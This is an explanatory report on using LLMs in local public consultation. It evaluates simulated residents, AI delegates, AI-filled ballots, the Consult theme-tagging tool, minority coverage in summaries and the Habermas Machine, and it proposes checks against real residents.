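A simulation can match individual people quite well and still fail to reproduce their disagreements. For *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 scenarios in which two to four people have a claim to the same thing, such as a sword that one person forged from another's iron. They asked 108 participants recruited in China and 24 LLM configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants. They measured the distance between two answers as the share of the points that would have to move to make them identical, and similarity as 1 minus the average distance.

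Average similarity was 0.70 both between two people and between a person and a model, but 0.83 between two models. The models' answers had only 32.6 per cent of the human variance along the main dimensions on which people's answers varied. People formed distinct camps in 14 scenarios, while models did so in 5.

The shared-tent scenario helps explain how a model can be as close to people as they are to one another. One group of people gave the original purchaser about 51 points and the other gave all 100. The models converged on 70. Suppose the groups are the same size and everyone in a group gives the same answer. Two randomly chosen people then differ by 0 half the time and by 0.49 (49 of the 100 points) the other half, which averages 0.245. A model that answers 70 differs from one group by 0.19 and from the other by 0.30, which also averages 0.245. By this measure the model matches people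 as well as another person does, although nobody in either group holds its view.

Mixing models adds variety, but not necessarily the variety found among the people being consulted. In one scenario, people agreed that a piece of amber belonged entirely to the person who finally picked it up, while the models split into two groups, both of which gave part of it to someone else. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that different models rarely gave similar answers when they played the same security experts, and that their answers were not equivalent to the real experts' either. A council that pooled such models would learn very little about its residents from the spread of answers, because the spread would reflect differences between the models.

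### Simulated groups agree too often

Discussion is harder to simulate than a survey, because errors in one reply feed into the next. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 real online discussions with LLM agents. The human groups had worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and decide which ones they must turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each agent the answer that one participant had held before the discussion. After the agents talked, Shao compared how often the agents and the people ended with identical answers.

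About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, and the share of human groups in full agreement ranges from 24 to 57 per cent depending on how their silence is treated. The AI agents almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison is probably with the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51.1 per cent reached full consensus, compared with 85.2 per cent of their simulated counterparts when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6 per cent in its reasoning mode. The gaps are 34 and 44 percentage points (95 per cent confidence intervals 19 to 49 and 30 to 59). Shao adopted this comparison after seeing the results, but the comparison planned in advance, which used all 100 groups, gave even larger gaps.

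Agreement among the agents did not reliably mean they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7 per cent of the time, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, telling agents to stay in role reduced consensus in chat mode from 98.7 to 81.7 per cent. Reminding them of their starting belief at every turn did not reduce it further.

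Shao's small second study suggests the opposite. In a replay of a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups, the agents held to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students did. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result is a reason not to correct simulated consensus by a fixed amount. On open-ended questions, Yao found that agents in a group discussion produced a wider spread of opinions than agents who each gave a single answer, but their personas had less effect. Detailed personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by only 15 per cent in a discussion, compared with 46 per cent when each agent answered alone.

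An agent that joins the majority may not have been persuaded in any useful sense. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions that depend on an unstated premise. For example, "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" depends on the Sagrada Familia being in Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The model switched to their answer between 8 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on which model it was.

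Ni and Zou then decoded each model's internal activity just as it began the wrong answer, to get a ranked list of the words it was poised to produce. In three of the four models, the original premise appeared in the top 100 more often than an unrelated entity did, by 85, 24 and 22 percentage points, but in the fourth the difference was only 3 points. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four, so the models could recover the premise from the question alone.

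Ni and Zou stress that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. Counting the decoded answers also did not generally produce more accurate decisions than counting the stated ones. But the experiment shows that stated agreement can depend heavily on the format. Hiding one model's earlier answer raised its rate of switching from 8 to 89 per cent. If a council let simulated residents debate, they could reach consensus or deadlock depending on which earlier messages each one saw.

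### Delegates on a public platform

Habermolt is a public website where AI delegates deliberate for real users. A delegate interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory of her views. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule she sets and joins those that its memory seems to cover. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add a statement of its own. If she chooses a deliberation herself, the delegate first interviews her about the topic.

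Opinions seem to vary more when they follow that interview. *Habermolt* compares the embeddings of opinions within each deliberation and reports a mean similarity of 0.745 for 766 opinions that delegates wrote alone and 0.649 for 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote alone opened with the words "Technical safety governance is".

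Thirty-three opinions is a small sample, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Some of the similarity may also come from delegates having little in memory about their users. All but one of the delegates in that deliberation had what the paper calls a substantial memory, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. However, delegates with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Delegates that users ran on outside systems, presumably with a wider range of models, had a mean similarity of 0.747. The most likely explanation is that a delegate gives the model's usual answer when it has nothing specific from its user on a topic.

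Users are supposed to catch such mistakes. They can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email shows them the action that an LLM rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose delegates on the platform had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. A correction also changes only the delegate's future opinions, and doesn't fix similar mistakes in past deliberations. The platform's consensus statements scored well for representativeness, but the judges were two LLMs that compared the statements with the delegates' profiles and opinions, so a user whose delegate had misdescribed her could have counted as well represented.

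### Votes for people who stay away

The case for AI delegates is strongest when people would otherwise go unheard, because even a rough guess at their views might be better than leaving them out. Habermolt's 159 agents submitted 2,404 opinions, about 15 each, which is more than most people would find the time to write. Many people also want a say but lack the digital skills or the confidence in institutions to take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites evidence that LLM representatives predict a person's policy choices better than her political orientation does.

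In *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested whether AI could stand in for voters in US national elections and in a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose projects for public money. They gave six LLMs voters' demographic details, political interests and stated priorities, and asked the models to fill in the voters' ballots. They then scored each AI ballot by how often it ranked pairs of options in the same order as the voter. Agreement was 84.5 per cent in the two-way US elections but only 5.7 per cent on the real Aarau ballot, which had many projects.

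The winning projects from AI and human ballots matched much better than the ballots themselves, especially under rules designed to represent voters proportionally. Suppose the town has £100,000 to spend. The usual method funds the most popular project, then the next most popular one that fits the remaining budget, so a £90,000 plaza with 600 votes uses nearly all the money. A rule called equal shares instead gives each of the 1,000 residents £100 to spend only on projects they voted for. The plaza's supporters have just £60,000, so it isn't funded, while 150 people who want a £10,000 crossing can pay for it. Under equal shares and a similar rule, the winners chosen by AI ballots matched those chosen by people 69.9 per cent on average, 31.6 per cent higher than under the usual method.

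Part of this robustness has little to do with AI. Cheap projects need so few supporters under equal shares that they tend to win regardless of who votes, so having an LLM fill in the ballots will also change the outcome little. In Aarau, 84 per cent of the winners stayed the same even when 80 per cent of the voters were removed.

Majumdar and colleagues removed 126 voters who seemed likely to abstain because of their low political engagement, then gave 94 of them AI representatives. Under equal shares, this recovered up to 50 per cent more of the lost match with the original outcome than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. But these "abstainers" had voted and answered surveys, which supplied the priorities used in the prompts. Leaving out those priorities reduced the match more than leaving out anything else. An LLM would have much less information about a resident who never fills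 in a form. Majumdar and colleagues do not advocate replacing voters, and they do not propose AI representation for people who abstain on purpose. They want any AI representation to be temporary, while the city works to bring the missing voters back.

### What a check against real people should show

Election results provide a check on simulated polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic surveys with the results of 14 races and found a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer. In a close race, a random sample of *n* voters typically misses the margin by about 1/√*n*, so an error of 8.3 points is typical of a random sample of about 145 people. Simulating a million voters would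 not help if they all shared the same bias. Real polls have biases too, since an error of 6.4 points corresponds to a random sample of only about 244 people.

There will never be such a test for residents' preferences about their high street, so the only available check is to ask people. The council would have to put the same questions to a random sample of residents, and finalize its simulation before looking at their answers. It should compare the spread of answers, the gaps between groups and the number of camps as well as the averages, because simulations get averages right most easily. The simulation should also do better than a simple method. In Aarau, a conventional statistical model did slightly better than the LLMs.

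The council could interview a sample of residents and use twins to make its estimate more precise, without replacing anyone. It would average the twins' answers for the whole town, then correct that average using the difference between the sampled residents' answers and their twins'. If twins' answers correlate with people's at *r*, the best version of this method multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *r*². At the correlation of 0.20 in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, that is 0.96, so 960 interviews supplemented by twins would be as precise as 1,000 interviews alone. Halving the number of interviews would take a correlation of about 0.71. The council would also need enough personal data to build a twin of every resident, which seems like too much to collect to avoid forty interviews.

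Simulated respondents are easier to justify when their answers aren't tallied. A council could use them before the consultation to look for objections that its questionnaire has missed, since a far-fetched objection is easy to discard. Yao found that describing each persona's occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in variety, and that adding more personas widened coverage more than adding detail to each one. Yao also warns that covering many viewpoints doesn't show how common each one is.

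AI delegates need to be checked against each person they represent. *Habermolt* cites a standard under which a delegate should lead the group to the same outcome as its user would have in person. That is worth testing, but the Aarau results show that a group outcome can stay the same even when many guesses about individuals are wrong. It would be safer to interview each user on the topic and submit nothing until she has approved the text. For abstainers who have agreed to be represented, the council could publish the result with and without the AI ballots. If the winner changes, the council could telephone those abstainers, since the list would be short.

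## Summarising thousands of written opinions

Suppose the council consults real residents, and 1,000 of them write a paragraph each. Councillors will read a few pages at most, so they need a summary. Thirty of the paragraphs come from the patients who can reach the clinic only by car, and one test of any summary is whether councillors would learn from it that these patients exist.

### From paragraphs to counts

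Officials traditionally read a sample of the replies, list the recurring themes, then go through every reply, mark which themes it mentions, and report the totals. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department recommends sampling 100 to 200 replies, and the whole exercise costs over half of a typical consultation's budget. If 3 per cent of residents mention a clinic, a random sample of 100 replies will contain about three mentions on average, which are easy to overlook, and has a 5 per cent chance of containing none.

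Consult, a tool built by a UK government team called the Incubator for AI, automates most of this work. The official record, DSIT's *Consult*, sets out the steps:

1. An LLM adds background about the proposal to the consultation question.
2. It labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It goes through the replies in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the themes in each batch.
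4. It merges the lists into a much shorter one.
5. It rewords the themes neutrally, so that "closure will ruin the shops" might become "effect on shops".
6. It returns to every reply and assigns it any number of themes, with a reason for each choice.

In later versions, officials edit and approve the list of themes before the last step. Software counts the themes, and officials write the report.

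The summary could lose the thirty patients' concern at several stages. If their letters are spread across twenty batches of 50, a typical batch contains one or two, which may not look like a theme. Merging the lists could fold "reaching the clinic" into "parking and access". The neutral wording is also a problem, because 300 mentions of "effect on shops" could come from people who expect the shops to thrive, people who expect them to close, or both. The council would have to split each count by what people want.

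### What an F1 score of 0.76 measures

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool for the first time on a live consultation, in which the Scottish government asked for views on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Each reply went to one of six officials, who read it alongside the themes Consult had assigned to it and corrected any that seemed wrong. The evaluators then treated the corrected version as the right answer.

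Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of assigned themes that are right) with recall *R* (the share of right themes that the tool assigned):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a resident writes that she needs her car to reach the clinic and that the ring road is already full. Consult assigns only the label "ring road", and a reviewer adds "clinic access". Precision is 1 because the label Consult assigned was correct, and recall is 1/2 because it found one of the two correct labels. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67. In Scotland, the average F1 score across all replies was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60 per cent of replies.

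A system can have a high average score and still miss a minority's concern entirely. Suppose Consult misses "clinic access" in all thirty letters from patients, gets one other theme right in each, and makes no other mistakes. Those letters score 0.67 and the remaining 970 score 1, so the average is 0.99, even though Consult counts no letters about clinic access.

The Scottish test shows some signs of this problem. Reviewers could mark a reply "Other" if its reason was missing from the list, and they used the label 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. About a third of the times they added it, they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or for general negativity, but Consult had evidently recorded some people with an unlisted reason as giving no reason. Looking back, the reviewers thought most of the missing themes had been on Consult's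 original long list, before the merging step and the officials' editing.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and that the corrections had little effect on the ranking. Most themes moved by about one place or less. But on the question they chose as an illustration, the corrections swapped the top two themes, which would change the reason a report listed first. Consult counted 318 replies for one theme and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

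The reviewers also edited Consult's answers instead of assigning themes from scratch, so a reviewer who accepted every answer without reading it would produce a perfect F1 score. The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. Its F1 score was 0.75 against themes that people had assigned without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when they started from its answers. The two tests used different questions, so the reviewers' starting point may not explain the whole gap.

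All these scores measure how well replies are assigned to a list of themes that is already fixed. The department's tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that analysts had found independently. If a theme is missing from the list, the tool can't assign it to any reply, so errors in the list add to errors in assignment. The department cites an experiment in which LLMs and people each sorted replies into their own themes, and the best F1 score was only 0.45.

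### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

Consult's best-known use came in 2025, when the Independent Water Commission reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. Checking every response in that time would have left about 1.6 seconds for each, so the experts can only have checked a sample. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400.

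The announcement also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match a group. If a third group of experts, no better than the first two, agreed with each of them 55 per cent of the time, and those agreements were independent, it would match at least one of them 1 − 0.45² ≈ 80 per cent of the time.

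If "agreed" means assigning exactly the same themes, a fairer figure is Consult's average agreement with a single group. This is (0.83 + *b*)/2, where *b* is the share of responses on which Consult matched both groups. Consult can match both groups only where they match each other, so *b* is at most 0.55. It can match exactly one group only where they differ, which is 45 per cent of the time, so *b* is at least 0.83 − 0.45 = 0.38. Consult's average agreement with a single group was therefore between 60.5 and 69 per cent. That is still higher than the 55 per cent agreement between the groups, but by much less than the headline 83 per cent. The F1 scores in the notes at the end of the announcement are directly comparable. They are 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group, and 0.74 between the groups.

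Even an otherwise fair comparison can favour Consult if reviewers start from its answers. Suppose two reviewers independently change Consult's themes on 20 per cent of responses. Each would agree with Consult 80 per cent of the time but with the other reviewer only about 64 per cent, so Consult would look more consistent than people just because both reviewers started from its themes.

The largest evaluation is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Agreement (F1) was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer and 0.710 between two reviewers, but everyone was editing Consult's suggestions, which weakens the result. The two scores also came from separate rounds, and officials gave feedback on the themes in between. On responses from a campaign website, Consult's F1 was about 0.42 and 0.46 against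 the two reviewers in the first round and 0.86 against one reviewer in the next, so the score depends on more than the tool.

DSIT reports that in an early test, Consult matched a senior adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, while two human labellers matched them 70 to 73 per cent of the time. That version ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027, according to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

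Even if the responses were sorted accurately, the counts would not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. For this reason, the Department for Transport advises its officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns and only 1,605 through the official consultation site. In one set of answers, the most common theme was nationalisation, but the 19 per cent who mentioned it were about 69 of the 361 people who had explained why they chose "other".

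The commission's policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, but most members of the public had no assurance that an expert would read theirs. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that somebody properly reads and considers every response.

### How well summaries represent minorities

Consult leaves the writing to officials, but an LLM can also write a summary directly from the replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well this works, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The study collected 3,000 opinions, from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, with subjects ranging from tipping to tariffs. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: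 representativeness (how well it reflected the rater's own view), informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymakers.

The researchers also gave LLMs the same rating task. The LLMs' ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4, which would account for only 16 per cent of the variance in people's ratings. The researchers instead trained a small judge model on 3,600 of the human ratings. On the rest, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, which is better but still modest. The LLMs' low correlations are a reason to be wary of Habermolt's good scores for representativeness, which came from two LLM judges.

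This judge scored summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, and then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference in a test of two models.

The researchers conclude that LLMs fail to make use of larger sets of opinions. But 100 opinions may already contain most of the common views, so adding more would raise the average score only slightly. Average scores also barely reflect how well a summary covers rare views. If a summary left out the town's thirty patients and their scores fell from 0.6 to 0, the average for all 1,000 residents would fall by only 0.018.

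To study minorities directly, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries scored lower on representing the opinions of those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The judge's 0-to-1 range covers eight points of the human rating scale, which the researchers had extended to include comparisons between summaries, so a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.64 of a point on the five-point scale. The gap between randomly chosen groups and everyone else was only 0.001 to 0.002.

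People can be wrong about whether their opinions are unusual, so the researchers also used embeddings to find opinions unlike others on the same side or the same subject. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs, 0.04 lower on AI, and about 0.036 lower across the ten original questions. Of the people in at least one of the two minorities, fewer than 10 per cent were in both. For example, one person who felt unusual had written that more data on tariffs was needed, which many others also thought. Another had written that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and didn't think this was unusual.

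The lower scores came from the judge model, which predicted how people would feel. It might mark down hesitant or oddly worded opinions even when a summary covers them. Some gap is also unavoidable, because a short summary can't include every unusual reason. But a gap at least ten times the size of the random one needs an explanation. The gap was largest on tariffs, where it was about as big as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores.

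### Merging the beliefs before writing

One possible remedy is belief-level aggregation, which merges people's beliefs in a separate step before an LLM writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* uses a rule that picks the position with the fewest disagreements with everyone's beliefs taken together. Suppose an LLM extracts these beliefs from five residents' paragraphs:

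| | Closure makes the street safer | The shops will cope | Patients can still reach the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Resident 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Resident 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Resident 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Resident 5 | no | no | yes |
| Merged | yes | yes | yes |

One resident disagrees with "yes, yes, yes" on safety, two on the shops and one on the clinic, which makes four disagreements. "Yes, no, yes" has five, and every other position has more. The LLM therefore receives three yeses and writes that residents expect the street to be safer, the shops to cope and patients to be able to reach the clinic, although three of the five residents disagree with part of that summary.

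These claims are not logically linked, so the rule takes the majority on each. If Resident 3 had not mentioned the shops, the vote on them would have been tied, and the method would have averaged the two best positions and produced a mixed view. When beliefs are yes-or-no, the result shows disagreement about a single claim only if the vote on it is exactly tied.

The researchers tested the method on reviews of 914 films. Each model wrote summaries either directly from a film's reviews or from merged beliefs about seven aspects of the film, such as plot and pacing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10. The table shows its scores for contrast (how clearly a summary conveys disagreement) and prevalence (how accurately it conveys how common each opinion is).

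| Model | Contrast, direct | Contrast, merged first | Prevalence, direct | Prevalence, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |

Merging the opinions first greatly improved the two LLaMA models' summaries, made little difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5's worse. Some of the LLaMA models' gain probably comes from having an easier task, since in one example they wrote programming instructions when asked to summarise the opinions directly. GPT-5 could already describe disagreements among the critics, but the merging rule removed most of them before GPT-5 started writing. The other models' good scores for contrast are harder to explain. The judge may have given credit for contrasts between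 aspects, such as strong acting and a weak plot, even where merging had removed the critics' disagreement about the acting. The judge was also an LLM, with the weaknesses that DeliberationBank found.

The separate merging step still seems worth having, because anyone can inspect its rule. The council could use a better rule and give the LLM the counts ("the shops will cope: 3 yes, 2 no") instead of a verdict. A summary can report both the majority and minority views, whereas a statement drafted for everyone to endorse may have to weigh one against the other.

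### Asking people whether they feel represented

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, reported that over 90 per cent of participants in its We the People project felt represented. This is encouraging, because people who felt ignored would have had a chance to say so, but it can't show that the summary was faithful.

If 90 per cent of the town's 1,000 residents felt represented, 100 would not, and all thirty patients could be among them. The figure also covers only the people who answered the question. If 600 residents complete a closing survey and 540 of them feel represented, the council has confirmed that 54 per cent of the people it consulted feel represented. Those who gave up early may have been the least satisfied.

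Participants also don't know how many others share their view, so they can check only whether the summary mentions it. A summary could include every view but present large groups as small and small groups as large, describing 650 opponents of daily closure as "a few residents", and still satisfy people who looked only for their own opinion. A vague summary could satisfy them too, since almost everyone can agree that residents want a safe and thriving high street.

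The council could test how much residents' sense of being represented depends on the summary's content by showing some of them a version written without their replies, or a summary from a similar town. If they feel almost as well represented by the substitute, their answers don't measure whether the summary captured what they wrote. The difference should be small for people with common views, because other people's replies make the same points. The thirty patients should feel much less well represented by a summary written without any of their letters.

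### Checks before publishing a summary

The most useful check is for two people to read a random sample of replies before they see any of the tool's output. They should list the themes separately, agree on a single list, and then each assign themes to the replies without conferring. The council can then compare the tool with each reader, and the readers with each other, on the same replies. It should report recall for each theme as well as the average F1. The readers need about 3/*p* replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that expresses a view held by a share *p* of respondents. That is 100 replies for a view held by 3 per cent and 300 for one held by 1 per cent. The Department for Transport uses a model with a similar aim to decide how many responses its reviewers should read, and lets them adjust the number as they go.

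A council can also test the process with invented replies. It could write thirty letters about deliveries to a care home, for example, each in different words, and mix them into a copy of the real data. If the theme is missing from the summary, the council can check the list after each step to find where it was lost. Repeating the test with five, ten and a hundred letters would show roughly how many people have to express a view before the summary mentions it.

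Someone should read every reply that ends up under "Other" or "No reason given". Reviewers for the Department for Work and Pensions marked 4.5 per cent of responses as "None of the above", which the Incubator for AI took as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. The same share in the town would be 45 replies, enough to include all thirty patients. The Incubator also found almost the same rate among people with and without a disability (4.41 and 4.39 per cent). That comparison is worth copying, but it can't detect the loss of a reason that is rare in both groups.

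An official can check the written summary by tracing each sentence back to the replies behind it and comparing words like "most" and "some" with the counts. If a campaign supplied many of the replies, the council should publish the counts with and without those replies.

Finally, the council can ask the people most at risk of being left out how well the summary reflects their view. The thirty patients and 200 randomly chosen residents could each rate it from 1 to 5. If ratings typically vary by about one point, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.2. A gap of 0.64, the largest in DeliberationBank, would be easy to detect, but one of 0.16, equivalent to the gap on the question about AI, would not. Because there are only thirty patients, the council can also show them the sentence about the clinic and ask what it gets wrong.

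## Drafting one statement that a divided group will endorse

A council deciding what to do about its high street may want a text that both supporters and opponents of closure would accept, as well as a summary. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to draft such texts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, describes the system and the experiments that tested it.

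### From five opinions to one text

The machine works with small groups, usually of five people, who never meet or talk to one another. If the question were whether to close the high street, it would go like this:

1. Each member writes an opinion in private. In the experiments people had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average, usually including a reason.
2. An LLM takes in the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
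3. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16, going by what that member wrote.
4. Software runs an election on the predicted rankings and keeps the winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's first statement.
6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement.
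7. The machine drafts again, using the critiques and the first statement as well as the opinions, and the members rank the new drafts.
8. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes.

To train the reward model, Tessler and colleagues split participants' real rankings into pairs of drafts, one preferred to the other. The model gives every draft a score for every person. If drafts A and B have scores *a* and *b* for one person, the chance that she prefers A is

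*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

If statements A and B have equal scores, there is a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer A, and this rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

The election uses only the order of each person's scores. It follows the Schulze method, which elects any draft that beats every other draft head-to-head, as weekend closure did in the town's rankings, and has a further procedure for when no draft does. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the method can override a minority to please a slight majority.

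Chooi and colleagues note that members see four winning drafts. Each is the best of 16, so the machine writes 64 drafts and discards 60 before anyone reads them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers what people want, whereas other methods ask them. If the reward model misjudges the one member who needs her car to reach the clinic, every draft that mentions the clinic could be among the 60, and her critique would be her only chance to get it back in.

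The predicted election seems to matter more than the quality of the writing. In their 2026 follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues report that they removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the election contributed most to the high endorsement.

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter LLM from 2022, and the reward model is a much smaller version of Chinchilla. Current models write far better. But the researchers' system did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model at the time, because they had trained theirs on people's actual rankings. A council that asks a chatbot to "find the common ground" in five letters isn't using the Habermas Machine, so it can't assume that the results below apply.

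### AI drafts against human drafts

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, but each result comes from a smaller number of them. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. The researchers picked one member of each group at random to mediate, trained that person to write group statements, and paid a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI statement 56 per cent of the time and the human one 44 per cent.

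The AI's lead in endorsement over the human mediators, who were not professionals, is solid but modest. AI statements were longer, at 126 words versus 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements higher, but the lead remained after correcting for length. Speed is the bigger practical difference, since the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less like the writer's personal opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. This experiment had no critique round, so these results apply only to first drafts.

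Critiques improved the statements. In three other sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new drafts, some from a machine that had received the critiques and some from one that hadn't. Groups ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher, so the effort people had put in is unlikely to be the only reason they preferred the revised statements.

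### How far opinions moved

The machine was trained only to write text that people would endorse. But Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their own positions before and after the session, and found that groups had become less divided.

Their index of group agreement is the difference between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other. A group of five split three to two scores 20 per cent, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main sets of groups, the average rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points. When one member joins the majority, a group's index rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. In the first set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

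To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to cause this, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions without a group statement. Agreement in these groups didn't change (the estimate was a fall of half a point), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically clear. This is the best evidence that the group statement itself affects agreement. The control is imperfect because these participants wrote no critiques and so spent less time thinking about the question.

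Mediation may bring opinions closer together even without an AI. In groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, opinions converged by a similar amount, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation itself could be the cause, whoever writes the statement. But this analysis was exploratory, and those groups had also read an AI statement.

Talking to an LLM one-to-one affects opinion differently from reading a group statement. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 such conversations about 65 policy questions. The questions came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public reads balanced briefings and discusses an issue in small groups. The polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by about 0.13, while the LLM conversations increased it by 0.10 to 0.11. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer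 together, but there was no sign that the LLM conversations did. A chatbot answers each person separately, whereas everyone in a group using the Habermas Machine sees the same few texts and picks one.

Asked at the end of each round whether their view had changed, participants said no 60 per cent of the time and said it had moved closer to the group's 30 per cent of the time. Yet in two thirds of cases they chose the group's final statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Perhaps the group statement expressed what they had meant all along better than they had managed in five minutes of typing, or perhaps they adopted its content without noticing. The answers don't show which explanation is right, but either way, a group that began with five differently worded opinions often ended with most of its members choosing the same text. An organiser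 who kept only the final statement would lose the variety of wording and reasons in the originals, even if nobody had changed sides.

### The minority in the text and in the group

A statement could win high average endorsement by giving the majority what it wants, so Tessler and colleagues measured how much each side's opinions had contributed to the text.

They used embeddings. For each question they took a sentence that agrees ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that disagrees, and computed the embedding of each, a list of 768 numbers. The line from one to the other serves as a scale. If *y* and *n* are the embeddings of the yes and no sentences, the position of any other text *x* along the line can be written as

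*s* = (*x* − *n*)·(*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²

which is 0 for the "no" sentence and 1 for the "yes" sentence. A group statement's position is then roughly a mixture of the two camps' positions:

statement = (1 − *w*) × majority + *w* × minority

The number *w* is the minority's weight. If the majority's opinions on closing the street average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.3, a statement at 0.655 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one at 0.62 gives it 0.36. In practice, the researchers estimated one weight for each split from many groups with that split, then averaged the weights.

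Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, exactly proportional to their numbers, and 0.36 after the critiques, about a quarter more than their share of the group. This is probably because the first draft leans towards the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

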